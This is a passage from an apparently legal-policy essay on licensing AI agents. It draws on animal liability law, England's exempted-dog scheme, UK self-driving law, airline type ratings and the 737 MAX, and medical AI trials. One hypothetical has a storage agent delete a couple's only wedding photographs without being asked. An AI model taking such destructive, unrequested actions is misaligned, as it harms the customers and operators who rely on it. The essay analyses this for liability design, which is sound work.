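Section 23 would not apply to an AI agent because it covers only animals, and lost data is probably not physical harm anyway. A legislature could write a similar rule for agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting the *Animals Act*, comparing the release of an agent to letting a wild animal loose. According to the paper, though, users would often escape liability because they could not have known their agent was dangerous. That defence would work only under the rule for domestic animals.

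Suppose a photography studio uses an agent to organise its storage. One night the disk is nearly full, and the agent deletes the only copy of a couple's wedding photographs to make room. The same model has already deleted customers' folders while working for several other operators. The studio's assistant, who supervises the agent, did not ask it to delete anything.

Under the English conditions, the deletion does not have to be likely, because losing the only copy is severe. The characteristic also fits *Mirvahedy* well. The agent normally leaves customers' folders alone but may delete them when space runs out, much as a terrified horse may break through a fence. The case would be different if the assistant had told the agent to delete everything more than five years old, forgetting that this included the wedding. The harm would then be severe only because of the agent's wide permissions,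 which are like the weight of Lord Nicholls's cow.

The American condition that the tendency be abnormal for its category is harder to apply. Copies of a model are identical, so if the category is that one model, a fault in every copy would count as normal, and the operator could use its prevalence as a defence. The agent should therefore be compared with storage agents in general.

The remaining condition is knowledge, and the result depends on who knew about the earlier deletions:

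| Who knew | If the studio must actually know | If reason to know is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant who supervises the agent | The studio is liable | The studio is liable |
| Nobody at the studio, but its own log records an earlier deletion | Not liable | Probably liable |
| The developer, which sent the studio a clear description of the fault | Liable only if someone in charge of the agent read it | Probably liable |
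| Other operators, who told nobody | Not liable | Not liable |

The studio is not automatically treated as knowing what the developer knows, because the developer is not its employee. The customer may have a claim against the developer instead. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that developers owe operators clear information about how to use an agent reliably, including a warning that it can make mistakes. A developer that had received several reports of deleted folders and did not tell operators would have breached that duty.

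If another company's copy of an agent deletes folders when the disk is full, the studio's copy will probably do so too, given the same tools and instructions. A bite by one Labrador is much weaker evidence that another Labrador will bite. The English rule that knowledge of the species is enough would therefore suit software, as would Indiana's rule on breeds. A studio that had heard of the fault could not defend itself by saying that its own copy had never caused trouble, but it could show a relevant difference, for example that the other operators had given their agents broader permissions.

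*The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that if misalignment is random and sporadic, a user will have difficulty knowing that an agent is dangerous. A large group of users can discover the danger much sooner. If the fault occurs on one night in 2,000, the studio would wait about five and a half years, on average, to see it. But if 1,000 operators each run a copy, about 15 of them will lose files in the first month. If those 15 tell the developer, the developer will know about the fault. Whether the other 985 or so count as knowing then depends on what the developer tells them.

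### System cards and incident reports as notice

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what faults they found. A card could give the studio notice, but only if it is specific. "The model may take unintended actions" is about as useful as telling a dog owner that dogs can bite. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) finds it understandable that owners are liable for bites, since they should know that dogs can bite. But scienter requires more than that general knowledge. A card saying that the model sometimes deletes folders when storage is low would give the studio knowledge closer to that of an owner who had seen Rocks snap at a neighbour.

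If every fault on a card made operators strictly liable, developers would have a reason to list every fault they could imagine. The cards would get longer, and operators would stop reading them. Herbosch similarly cautions that people who see too many warnings pay less attention to the important ones. A legislature could prevent this by counting only faults that the developer had observed and had described together with their circumstances and a way to avoid them.

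An incident report is better evidence than a general warning because it describes something that happened, but it gives notice only to people who receive it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical incidents. Those reports go to the state, and the loss of a few wedding albums would be unlikely to count as critical. The studio would need a notice from the developer, like the recall letters sent to car owners.

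### Whether an update makes a new animal

Suppose the developer replaces the model a month after the deletion. If the new version were treated as a new animal, the studio would no longer count as knowing of any danger, even if the fault remained. With updates every few weeks, no operator would count as knowing of a danger for long. But if the old record counted forever, the developer would get no credit for repairing the fault.

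A sensible rule would presume that the fault remains until a test shows otherwise. If the new version still deleted folders on one night in 2,000, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 simulated nights without a deletion (0.9995⁶⁰⁰⁰). A clean result would therefore be good evidence of a repair, if the simulation included nearly full disks.

The developer would also need records of how each version behaved. Herbosch considers accurate logs especially important for agents that receive updates or keep learning while in use. As another way to keep track, *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests having people deploy agents through limited-liability companies called A-corps. Knowledge of a fault could then be attributed to the company even after it changed models, though an owner might close a company with a bad record and start another.

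### The incentive not to look

The main objection to scienter is that it rewards keepers for not finding out about dangers. Suppose the studio could read its logs and the developer's notices for $200 a year, and could remove the agent's permission to delete folders for another $100. If it does nothing, it can expect about 0.18 deletions a year (365 ÷ 2,000), which at $5,000 each is about $900 of harm to customers. Spending $300 to prevent that harm is clearly worthwhile. But if the studio is liable only for what it actually knows, it owes no damages for a danger it hasn't discovered, so it would need some other reason to spend the money, such as keeping its customers.

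New York tried something similar. In *Bard v Jahnke* (2006), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that owners of domestic animals could be liable only under scienter, not for ordinary negligence. A carpenter therefore lost his case after a breeding bull slammed him into the pipes of a cow stall, even though nobody had told him that the bull was loose in the barn. The court overruled that part of the decision in *Flanders* in April 2025, writing that the old rule gave owners "little reason to familiarize themselves with any potential proclivities" of their animals. It did not have figures on how many owners had avoided finding out, but its reasoning would apply to the studio too.

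The court remedied this by allowing negligence claims alongside scienter, as about 36 states already did. This is probably the best protection against deliberate ignorance, since a jury can find that it was careless not to look. Herbosch argues that an operator's duty of care covers the decisions to start using an agent and to keep relying on it, and that the operator needs to foresee only the general category of harm. Kolt's doubts about foreseeability matter little here, because anyone who lets software delete files can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones.

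A "reason to know" rule also helps, though less than it seems to. In American law, a person usually has "reason to know" something if the facts they already have would lead a sensible person to conclude it. "Should have known" can also cover facts that a careful person would have found. A studio has reason to know of a danger if it ignores a warning on its screen, but it may not if it has turned warnings off.

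Compulsory logging could close that gap. Yao proposes that whichever company controls the logging, whether developer or operator, should keep tamper-evident records of an agent's instructions, actions and approvals. If records are missing, a court could draw conclusions against that company. According to Herbosch, the EU's AI Act already has a logging requirement. But a log that nobody reads does not make anyone more careful, so a legislature would have to treat the operator as knowing what is in it. That would be harsh on a four-person studio with thousands of log lines a night. The legislature could limit the rule to serious events, such as an agent deleting a folder that no instruction had mentioned.

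A duty to report incidents would spread knowledge to operators who have not yet suffered a loss. But an operator that reports a deletion proves that it knew about the fault, so some operators would keep quiet. They would gain nothing by doing so if an operator counted as knowing about the fault from the moment its log recorded the deletion.

### A reason to review the licence

Dog teams retake their exam every year whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under scienter, a keeper's legal position changes when the keeper learns of a danger, and a joint licence could require a review at that point. After a credible report that the model deletes folders, the studio would have to remove the permission, require the assistant's approval for each deletion, or have the agent and assistant tested again. If it changed nothing, it would be strictly liable for the next deletion of that kind. Near misses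 should also trigger a review, because a deletion that the assistant cancels just in time warns the studio of the danger, as Rocks's snapping warned the Easons.

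## Exempted dogs in England: a permit that depends on dog and keeper

Strict liability and scienter determine who pays after an animal has hurt someone, but the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 can apply before any harm occurs. Police in England and Wales can seize a dog because it looks like a type that Parliament has banned, even if it has never threatened anybody. A court can then allow a particular person to keep it. The permit, called a certificate of exemption, is close to a joint licence because the court has to consider both the dog and the person.

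The ban covers the pit bull terrier, Japanese tosa, dogo Argentino, fila Brasileiro and, since 2024, the XL Bully, the largest kind of American bully dog. According to the government's guidance, *Controlling your dog in public*, a dog's type depends on its appearance, not its breed or name. A police or council expert judges the type, and if the case goes to court, the owner must prove that the dog is not a banned type. Keeping a banned dog illegally can lead to an unlimited fine, six months in prison or both.

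### What the court considers

Section 4B of the Act applies when police have seized a banned dog but nobody faces prosecution. The court must order the dog's destruction unless it is satisfied that the dog would not be a danger to public safety. According to a judgment published by the National Archives, the court must consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether the owner, or whoever is in charge of the dog for the time being, is "a fit and proper person". Courts apply the same test after a conviction.

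Parliament added the test of whether the keeper is "fit and proper" in 2014. Two years earlier, the High Court had ruled that only the dog's characteristics counted, as the Crown Prosecution Service explains in *"Section 1 dogs" and other dogs*. Under that ruling, a gentle dog could go home with someone likely to make it dangerous. Parliament did not define "fit and proper", so the test is open to a good deal of legal argument, according to 1MCB's barristers' commentary, *30 years of the Dangerous Dogs Act*.

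An exempted dog can now lose its exemption and be destroyed because of its keeper. *Stronge, R (On the Application Of) v The Commissioner of Police*, published by the National Archives, concerns an exempted dog called Bleu, whose keeper had failed to keep him muzzled and on a lead in public. In February 2018 magistrates in Uxbridge sentenced the keeper for three such offences and banned him from keeping a dog for five years. The police had not suggested that Bleu's temperament or behaviour made him dangerous, but the magistrates ordered his destruction because the keeper was not a fit and proper person to be in charge of him.

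The court predicts from the evidence whether the dog will hurt someone, and there is no pass mark. Unlike the examiner of an explosives-dog team, it does not have to test how the dog reacts to a stranger or whether the owner can hold it back. Its mistakes are also hard to count, because a dangerous dog that it spares may attack someone, but nobody finds out if a dog it had destroyed was safe.

### The conditions, and who may take over the dog

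A court that spares the dog makes a "contingent destruction order", under which the dog will be put down unless its keeper meets certain conditions in time. Under *The Dangerous Dogs Exemption Schemes (England and Wales) Order 2015*, the keeper of an adult dog normally has two months to get it neutered and microchipped and to obtain the certificate, which costs £77 plus tax. Until July 2026 the keeper also had to insure the dog.

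Further rules apply for the rest of the dog's life. It must live at the certificate holder's address, except for up to 30 days a year, and wear a muzzle and lead in public. The home must be secure enough that the dog can't escape. The holder must let the police read the microchip and must show them the certificate within five days of being asked. If the holder breaks these rules, the dog is no longer exempt and the police can seize it.

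The certificate can pass to someone else only if the holder dies or becomes too ill to be in charge of the dog. Divorce or the loss of a home is not enough. The new person must give their details to the police at least two weeks before applying to a magistrates' court, and must normally apply within six weeks of the death or the doctor's letter. The court then reconsiders the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and considers whether the new person is fit to be in charge of it. Meanwhile the dog may live with the applicant, muzzled in public as before. If the applicant misses the deadline and the court does not extend it, the dog loses its exemption.

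These limits are much stricter than those for explosives dogs because Parliament wanted the banned types to die out, and a market in exempted dogs would defeat that purpose. A government licensing useful AI agents would have no such reason to stop a competent new operator from taking over.

However, the person walking an exempted dog need not be the certificate holder. The government's guidance, *Ban on XL Bully dogs*, allows anyone aged 16 or over to hold the lead if they can hold it securely. A court may therefore have examined the certificate holder's fitness in detail without considering the teenager who walks the dog.

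### Registering 57,000 dogs

The government let owners of XL Bullies apply to register their dogs from 14 November 2023 to 31 January 2024, the day before the ban on keeping them took full effect. According to the *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026), more than 57,000 registered. Owners of another 406 dogs had them put down and claimed compensation.

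To register, owners had to pay a fee, insure and microchip the dog, and have it neutered by a deadline, as Jersey Evening Post reported at the time. They did not have to go to court, so the scheme dropped the individual assessment:

| | Exemption by a court | XL Bully registration, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged the dog's type | A police or council expert | The owner |
| Temperament and past behaviour | The court had to consider them | No individual assessment |
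| Whether the keeper was fit and proper | The court had to consider it | No individual assessment |
| Neutering, microchip and insurance | Required | Required |
| Muzzle and lead in public | Required | Required |

Many owners could not tell whether their dog counted as an XL Bully, and the government advised them to register if in doubt. The UK Parliament petition *Provide a legal pathway to “de-exempt” XL Bully dogs* gathered 12,541 signatures from people who wanted a way to reverse registrations made as a precaution. The government has since let owners apply to withdraw a certificate, but it again leaves them to judge the dog's type, and an owner who withdraws the certificate of a real XL Bully commits a crime.

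The number of dogs explains why nobody held hearings. Half-hour hearings for 57,000 dogs would have filled more than a hundred courtrooms, sitting five hours a day, for the whole registration period. The government originally estimated 10,000 dogs, according to the Animal Sentience Committee (2025), which advises on how policies affect animals' welfare. Even hearings for that many would have needed nearly 20 courtrooms. Checking applicants against police records and sending only the doubtful cases to court would have taken less court time.

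Owners who missed the deadline are now assessed individually again, because only a court can authorise a new exemption. Dogs already on the register stay there without an individual assessment. Defra, the environment department, counted 55,837 registered XL Bullies in England and Wales in January 2026, excluding those that had died or gone abroad (*Request for information*, 2026).

### The only insurer withdraws

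Compulsory insurance was meant to ensure that victims could be compensated even if the owner had no money. The March 2024 version of the guidance, *Ban on XL Bully dogs* (2024), required the policy to cover death or injury to other people, to be renewed annually for the dog's lifetime, and to be in the certificate holder's name. The policy did not have to cover relatives who lived with the holder, although they probably spent the most time with the dog.

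Dogs Trust, a charity that opposes the ban, was the only organisation in the UK to offer suitable insurance, which it included in its membership scheme. The charity explains in *Companion Club changes* that membership doubled after the XL Bully ban and that claims also rose. It decided it could not keep paying for the cover and removed it from 1 July 2026.

Officials from across the UK looked for another insurer and consulted the industry's trade association, but no company was willing. The Scottish Government called this a "market failure" in its explanation, which is included in the Scottish Parliament's *Note by the Clerk on the Dangerous Dogs (Compensation and Exemption Schemes)* (2026). If the insurance requirement had stayed, tens of thousands of owners would have become offenders as their policies ran out. The UK government therefore removed it in England and Wales from the same date,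 as announced in *New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds* (2026).

Owners are still responsible for the harm their dogs do, but a seriously injured victim may now have a claim against someone who cannot pay it, which is the problem insurance was supposed to solve. A government that required insurance to license AI agents would need a plan for the same situation, such as a fund that all operators pay into. Otherwise it might have to choose between shutting down every licensed agent and dropping the requirement.

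### Attacks since the ban

The number of attacks has not fallen. According to the BBC's *'Our son's jaw was left in pieces after dog attack'*, 42 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales recorded 30,276 offences in which an out-of-control dog injured a person or guide dog in 2023, 31,276 in 2024 and 32,746 in 2025. Growth slowed from 21% in 2023 to 3% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The ban may have helped, but the figures include dogs of every type, and growth might have slowed without it.

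The BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?* reports almost 11,000 hospital admissions for dog bites in England, but this figure also covers all dogs, so it does not settle the matter. Nobody has to report a bite, and the Animal Sentience Committee found no reliable statistics on bite rates by breed. It described an "evidence void" underlying the legislation.

At least six people died in attacks involving XL Bullies in the year after the ban, according to the BBC's *'I dread the phone ringing'*. The police lead on dangerous dogs expected attacks to get worse before they got better, because dogs bought before the ban were still growing up. Two dogs killed one of the victims, Esther Martin, at her son-in-law's house in Essex two days after the ban began. A court jailed the son-in-law for ten years for owning one of the dogs, Webb (2026) reports in *Fresh demands to protect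 public after Panorama XL bully scrutiny*.

A muzzle-and-lead rule for public places does not protect people inside a house. The government has since added a condition for private places. From 1 November 2026, an adult must supervise any child under 12 who is close to a banned dog. Compliance depends on the person at home, whom the mass registration never assessed.

Enforcement has been expensive. Police seized 4,586 suspected banned dogs between February and September 2024 (Jacques, 2025, *More than 4,500 XL Bully dogs seized by police since ban*). Forces put the cost of kennelling at £25 million a year, about six times the earlier figure (BBC, *100 dogs a month destroyed since XL bully ban*). The government has contributed £9.5 million towards kennels and vets. The police might have prevented more injuries by spending some of this money on owners whom neighbours had already complained about.

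### Whether breed is a good guide to danger

Many veterinary and animal welfare groups want to abolish the list of banned types. The Dog Control Coalition, which represents several of them, argues that any dog can be a risk if it was bred irresponsibly or has not learned to behave around people and other dogs. Mansfield (2026) reports in *Targeting XL Bully won’t solve dog aggression, new study warns* that Lisa Sparkes, a criminologist at Bangor University, also wants the law to focus on ownership, training and socialisation.

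The behaviourist Jo-Rosie Haffenden objects that the XL Bully is only a legal type. In Countryfile's *Two years on*, she says the law has grouped together dogs with very different genetics and histories because they look alike. She also cites a review of international data that concluded breed bans reduce neither the number of bites nor their severity.

The government replies that XL Bullies were disproportionately involved in the rise in attacks before the ban. It accepts that its evidence was limited but still considers the law an important part of protecting the public. An earlier letter from the Animal Sentience Committee (2024) gave a better reason for treating some dogs differently, which is that any dog can bite but a strong one is difficult or impossible to restrain. One type of dog could therefore cause many more deaths than others even if it were no more likely to bite.

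A rough calculation supports this. There are about 60,000 exemption certificates across the UK, so six deaths in a year is one for every 10,000 registered dogs. If all of Britain's ten million or more dogs killed people at that rate, there would be at least a thousand deaths a year, but such deaths are rare. Some of the six attacks may have involved unregistered dogs, but only an enormous number of unregistered dogs could explain the difference. XL Bullies are therefore probably much deadlier than the average dog. The calculation cannot show how much of this is due to the dogs and how much to the people who choose to own them.

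Haffenden would prefer a system like Spain's. By her account, the owner of a dog above a certain weight there must show that they are physically and mentally capable of handling it. A dog's weight is easier to measure than its type, and this system assesses the person directly. It would also have covered owners whom the British registration scheme accepted with a form and a fee.

### Registration is not assessment

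The dog law shows that a government can make a permit depend on both the risky thing and its keeper, and can require insurance as long as someone is willing to sell it. But when tens of thousands of people already have the thing, officials are likely to register them all without assessing each case.

A joint licence for AI agents would start with the same backlog. The joinery firm and the photography studio would each submit a form naming their agent and the person who supervises it, and the regulator would approve both immediately. The register would identify each agent's operator, but it would not show whether the office manager ever reads the orders she approves. To assess applicants properly, the regulator could first require licences for a small class of agents, such as those that can spend large sums without approval, and extend the requirement only as fast as it could examine the applicants.

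## Driverless vehicles and aircraft: machine and operator approved separately

A certificate of exemption covers a named pair, letting one person keep one dog. The main alternative is to approve the machine and its operator separately. With ordinary cars, officials approve the car, an examiner tests the driver, and a licensed driver may then drive almost any approved car. Britain has adapted this approach for cars that drive themselves, and aviation authorities have used a stricter version of it for decades.

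### Britain's self-driving test

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody needs to watch the road in case they have to step in immediately.

Whether a car passes depends on where and when it will drive itself, so it could pass for motorways in dry weather and fail for city streets. The authorisation has to specify those places and circumstances, much as a European airport dog team is approved for cargo or for the terminal. The transport secretary may authorise a single vehicle or a whole type. A type has to be described so that one assessment applies equally to every vehicle in it, and dogs could not be assessed by type in this way.

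The Act requires the government to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's draft safety principles, proposes to judge whether cars meet this standard mainly by their behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. Officials have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. Some critics consider the standard too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. The government replies that careful and competent drivers are better than average, and that a higher standard would delay cars that could prevent injuries.

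The government cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, as evidence that such cars can be safe. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that results from American cities will necessarily apply to London's complicated streets. They might not apply to another operator either, because Waymo both developed the driving system and oversaw the journeys, and its figures measure the system and the oversight together.

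### Who answers for the journey

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. This will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer. The entity must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), explains that its funds must cover software updates for the vehicle's whole life, as well as any penalties. A public register will show which entity is responsible for which vehicles.

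Vehicles that will make journeys with nobody on board who is ready to drive, such as driverless taxis, also need a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems, from a flat tyre to a passenger who falls ill. The operator may hire another firm for maintenance or remote assistance but keeps the legal responsibility.

One company can be both the self-driving entity and the operator, and the government wants to design the two schemes to fit together. Where they are different companies, the Act lets the regulator fine the self-driving entity if a car commits a traffic offence while driving itself. The regulator doesn't have to show that the entity broke any rule, but it can't impose the fine if the operator's failure to meet its licence requirements wholly caused the offence. So if both companies did their jobs and the car still ran a red light because their systems worked badly together,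 the regulator can fine the self-driving entity.

| What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | The self-driving entity, unless the operator's breach was the whole cause |
| A driverless taxi breaks down and nobody responds | The operator |
| The person on board fails to take over after a proper warning | That person, once the time to take over has run out |
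| The person on board leaves the car where it has parked illegally | That person |

Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to work out which company was at fault.

### The person in the driving seat

Other cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey and need somebody on board for the rest. Under the Act, this person is the "user-in-charge" while the car is driving itself. They must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat, but they don't have to watch the road. The Department for Transport expects that they will be allowed to use the car's built-in screen, but not a mobile phone.

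A user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If it speeds, the user commits no offence. The protection can continue briefly after they take over, if the car has left them in a situation that even a careful and competent driver could not have handled. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or offences that occur after the user deliberately tampers with the car so that it will drive itself outside its authorised area.

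The immunity also ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. The Act does not set the length of this "transition period". An international rule for lane-keeping systems requires at least ten seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 310 metres. If the user does not respond, the car must still deal with that safely, for example by stopping.

The handover depends on the car and the person together, so approving them separately could easily miss a problem. The government's draft safety principles concern how the vehicle drives, so they leave out the handover, which officials plan to deal with in other rules. The user's driving licence only shows that they can drive a car themselves. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport was still asking whether users should have special training and whether all makes should signal a handover in the same way.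 A driver used to a loud chime in their own car may be slow to understand a flashing light in a hired one.

### What is in force in December 2026

Most of this system does not operate yet. In the UK Parliament's text of the Act, updated to June 2026, the whole part on authorisation and operator licensing was still marked as not in force. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, and the consultation on the draft closed only in September 2026. Without authorised vehicles there can be no users-in-charge, so the immunity protects nobody yet.

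The government has been able to grant permits for automated passenger services since 15 May 2026. It cannot yet impose the Act's civil penalties on permit holders who break their conditions, because those provisions have not come into force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

These permits are the part of the UK Act closest to a joint licence. Each is issued to a particular company or person and specifies the vehicles, the area and the period. But it may give only a description of the vehicles, so a company could replace a damaged car with another that fits the description. For a service like a taxi, the local licensing authority must also consent. If it does not answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed.

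On 3 September 2026 Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began London's first paid robotaxi rides in cars that Transport for London (TfL) had licensed under the older system for ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the whole journey. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that nobody in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process. TfL approved up to 15 cars for a year, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee. The rides still had licensed drivers at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

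The London service needed three licences, which New Mobility News' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026) calls a "triple lock". Uber already had one as a private hire operator, Wayve's safety drivers had their own, and TfL then licensed the cars. None of the three is a licence for automated driving. The drivers have been trained for this work, but they hold the same TfL licence as minicab drivers, which does not show that they are good at supervising automated driving.

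### Three approvals for an airliner

An airline flight also depends on three main approvals, but the people who grant them pay much more attention to how the parts fit together. A manufacturer earns a type certificate once for each aircraft design, when an aviation authority finds that the design meets the safety rules. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate to show that it matches the design and is in a safe condition.

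The pilot needs a type rating for that model or for a group of closely related ones. To earn it, the pilot studies the aircraft's systems, practises normal and emergency procedures, usually in a simulator, and passes a flying test. In the European Union the rating lasts a year, and the pilot has to pass another check to renew it.

An airline needs an air operator certificate, which covers its management, maintenance, training and procedures. The certificate or the papers attached to it also list the models the airline may fly. Before an American airline adds a model it has never used, it normally has to complete at least 50 hours of proving flights, or 100 if the model is new to airline service. These flights test the airline and the model together. No authority tests every pairing of pilot and individual aircraft, which would number 25,000 at an airline with 50 jets and 500 pilots.

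### When the manufacturer changes the aircraft

Boeing obtained a type certificate for the 737 in 1967. It has since lengthened the aircraft, replaced the engines and modernised the cockpit, and each time it had the changes certified by amending the original certificate. In the United States, one pilot type rating covers every version.

A pilot who moves to a new version of an aircraft takes "differences training", which covers only what has changed. To decide how much training a new version requires, a board at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compares it with the existing one and assigns a level from A to E. At level A, pilots can read about the changes in a bulletin. Level B adds teaching such as a computer course, and levels C and D require practice on increasingly realistic training devices. Level E requires training in a full simulator or the aircraft itself, and pilots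 normally need a separate type rating.

This saves experienced pilots from relearning what they already know. But the board can assign the right level only if the manufacturer tells it about every change that matters to pilots.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines mounted further forward than on earlier versions, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

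The FAA assigned level B training, so pilots who already flew the 737 could move to the MAX after a computer course, with no simulator time. The manual did not explain MCAS. The US House transport committee, in its final report on the aircraft (2020), described how Boeing had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out. The officials responsible for training agreed, unaware that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required it.

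On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a MAX from Bali to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The pilots, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who could not hold the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

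Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its final report on the accident (2019). They included the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, and the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training, which made it harder for pilots to respond. The other factors included the badly calibrated sensor, the previous crew's incomplete fault report, and the last crew's handling of the emergency. Better training might therefore have saved the flight, but the aircraft also needed a safer design.

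After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the stabiliser motor. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar false reading and switched off the motor. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report (2019), the pilots then could not move the stabiliser by hand. The aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the hand wheel hard to turn. The motor was later switched back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. A bulletin had described the procedure, but the pilots had not practised it under those conditions.

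Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that these tests had not simulated the sensor fault behind such an activation. In a real failure, the faulty sensor would also make the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings, so the pilots would have much more to deal with than in the tests.

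According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic". This result should have alarmed Boeing, whose safety case assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too high. Pilots had to complete simulator training before flying the plane, but they did not need a new type rating because the FAA judged that the changes and the extra training were enough.

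### What separate approval buys and what it misses

Separate approval makes it easy to replace people and machines. If a pilot breaks a leg, the airline can call in another with the same rating, and the aircraft can still leave on time. An explosives dog, which is certified together with its handler, would have to stop work if the handler were injured.

Separate approval can also make clear who has to fix a problem. Under the British Act, the self-driving entity has to correct a fault in how the car drives, and the operator has to get a stranded passenger out. A certificate for a named pair shows that the two passed together, but not which of them should fix a failure.

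Separate approval is weak because the people examining one part have to make assumptions about the other. Boeing's engineers treated a false activation of MCAS as manageable because they expected trained pilots to deal with it. The FAA's training experts approved a short course because they did not know how powerful MCAS had become. The Lion Air aircraft had a valid certificate and its pilots had valid ratings, but nobody had tested ordinary pilots on a false activation with all the warnings it would set off.

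The same thing could happen with driverless taxis. Suppose a car stops and asks for advice whenever the traffic lights are out, and a remote assistant can answer each request in 30 seconds. The car and the assistant would both do well if tested separately. But if a power cut stops 40 cars at once and one assistant has to help them all, the last car will block its junction for 20 minutes. The Department for Transport has asked how many vehicles one assistant should be allowed to support, and a regulator could only answer that by testing the assistant and the cars together.

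A joint test has to include the failures that depend on both the person and the machine. Naming a pilot and an aircraft on one certificate would not have prevented the MAX crashes. Examiners could have tested every pilot in his or her own aircraft every year, but they would have missed the danger if the sensors were always working. Because every MAX had the same software, a single trial with ordinary pilots, a faulty sensor and all the warnings it triggered could have revealed the danger for the whole fleet.

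### A type rating for software

An office manager with a type rating for the joinery firm's purchasing agent could supervise any copy of it. She would have to show in a test that she can spot a bad substitution, stop an order and notice when the agent has misunderstood a job list. If she left, the firm could hire somebody with the same rating. An update that only changed the layout of the invoices would require just a short note, like level A. If an update let the agent replace out-of-stock parts without asking, she would first have to work through simulated orders, including one for a bracket that is too weak.

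The definition of an agent's type would have to include the permissions and tools the firm gives it. Even aircraft of the same model can differ in important ways. On the MAX, a warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, and it did not appear on the Lion Air flight. Two copies of a purchasing agent may differ far more if one can spend $300 without approval and the other $30,000.

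An independent body, not the developer, should decide whether an update is minor, and it would need access to the developer's test results. Boeing stood to lose $1 million an aircraft on one contract if pilots needed more training for its new version. A software company would have a similar reason to avoid making its customers stop work for a test.

A type rating falls between approving the machine and operator separately and approving them as a named pair. It suits machines that come in identical copies, as long as someone checks that they are still identical after each update.

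## Medical AI: results with and without a clinician, and staged approval in Utah

Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS in about four seconds. Medical researchers can often measure what people do with an AI system instead of assuming it, by giving the same cases to the system alone and to people using it. If the two scores were usually close, a regulator could test the system once and ignore who used it.

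### When members of the public use the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford trial in which the two scores were far apart. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Most participants used one of three language models, assigned at random (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

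Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively, no better than people without a model.

Participants often left out details the model needed, since a patient may not know which symptoms matter. The model mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but many participants left it out of their answers.

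These models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. But the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could hardly have closed the gap. To close it, a newer model would have to get more information from the patient, for example by asking better questions. The participants were also working from a script, and someone with a real headache could answer such questions more fully.

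Bean and colleagues found that neither exam-style questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. A regulator that wants to know how well office managers supervise a purchasing agent may therefore have to test real managers, even though simulating them would be faster and cheaper.

### When a doctor makes the AI's result worse

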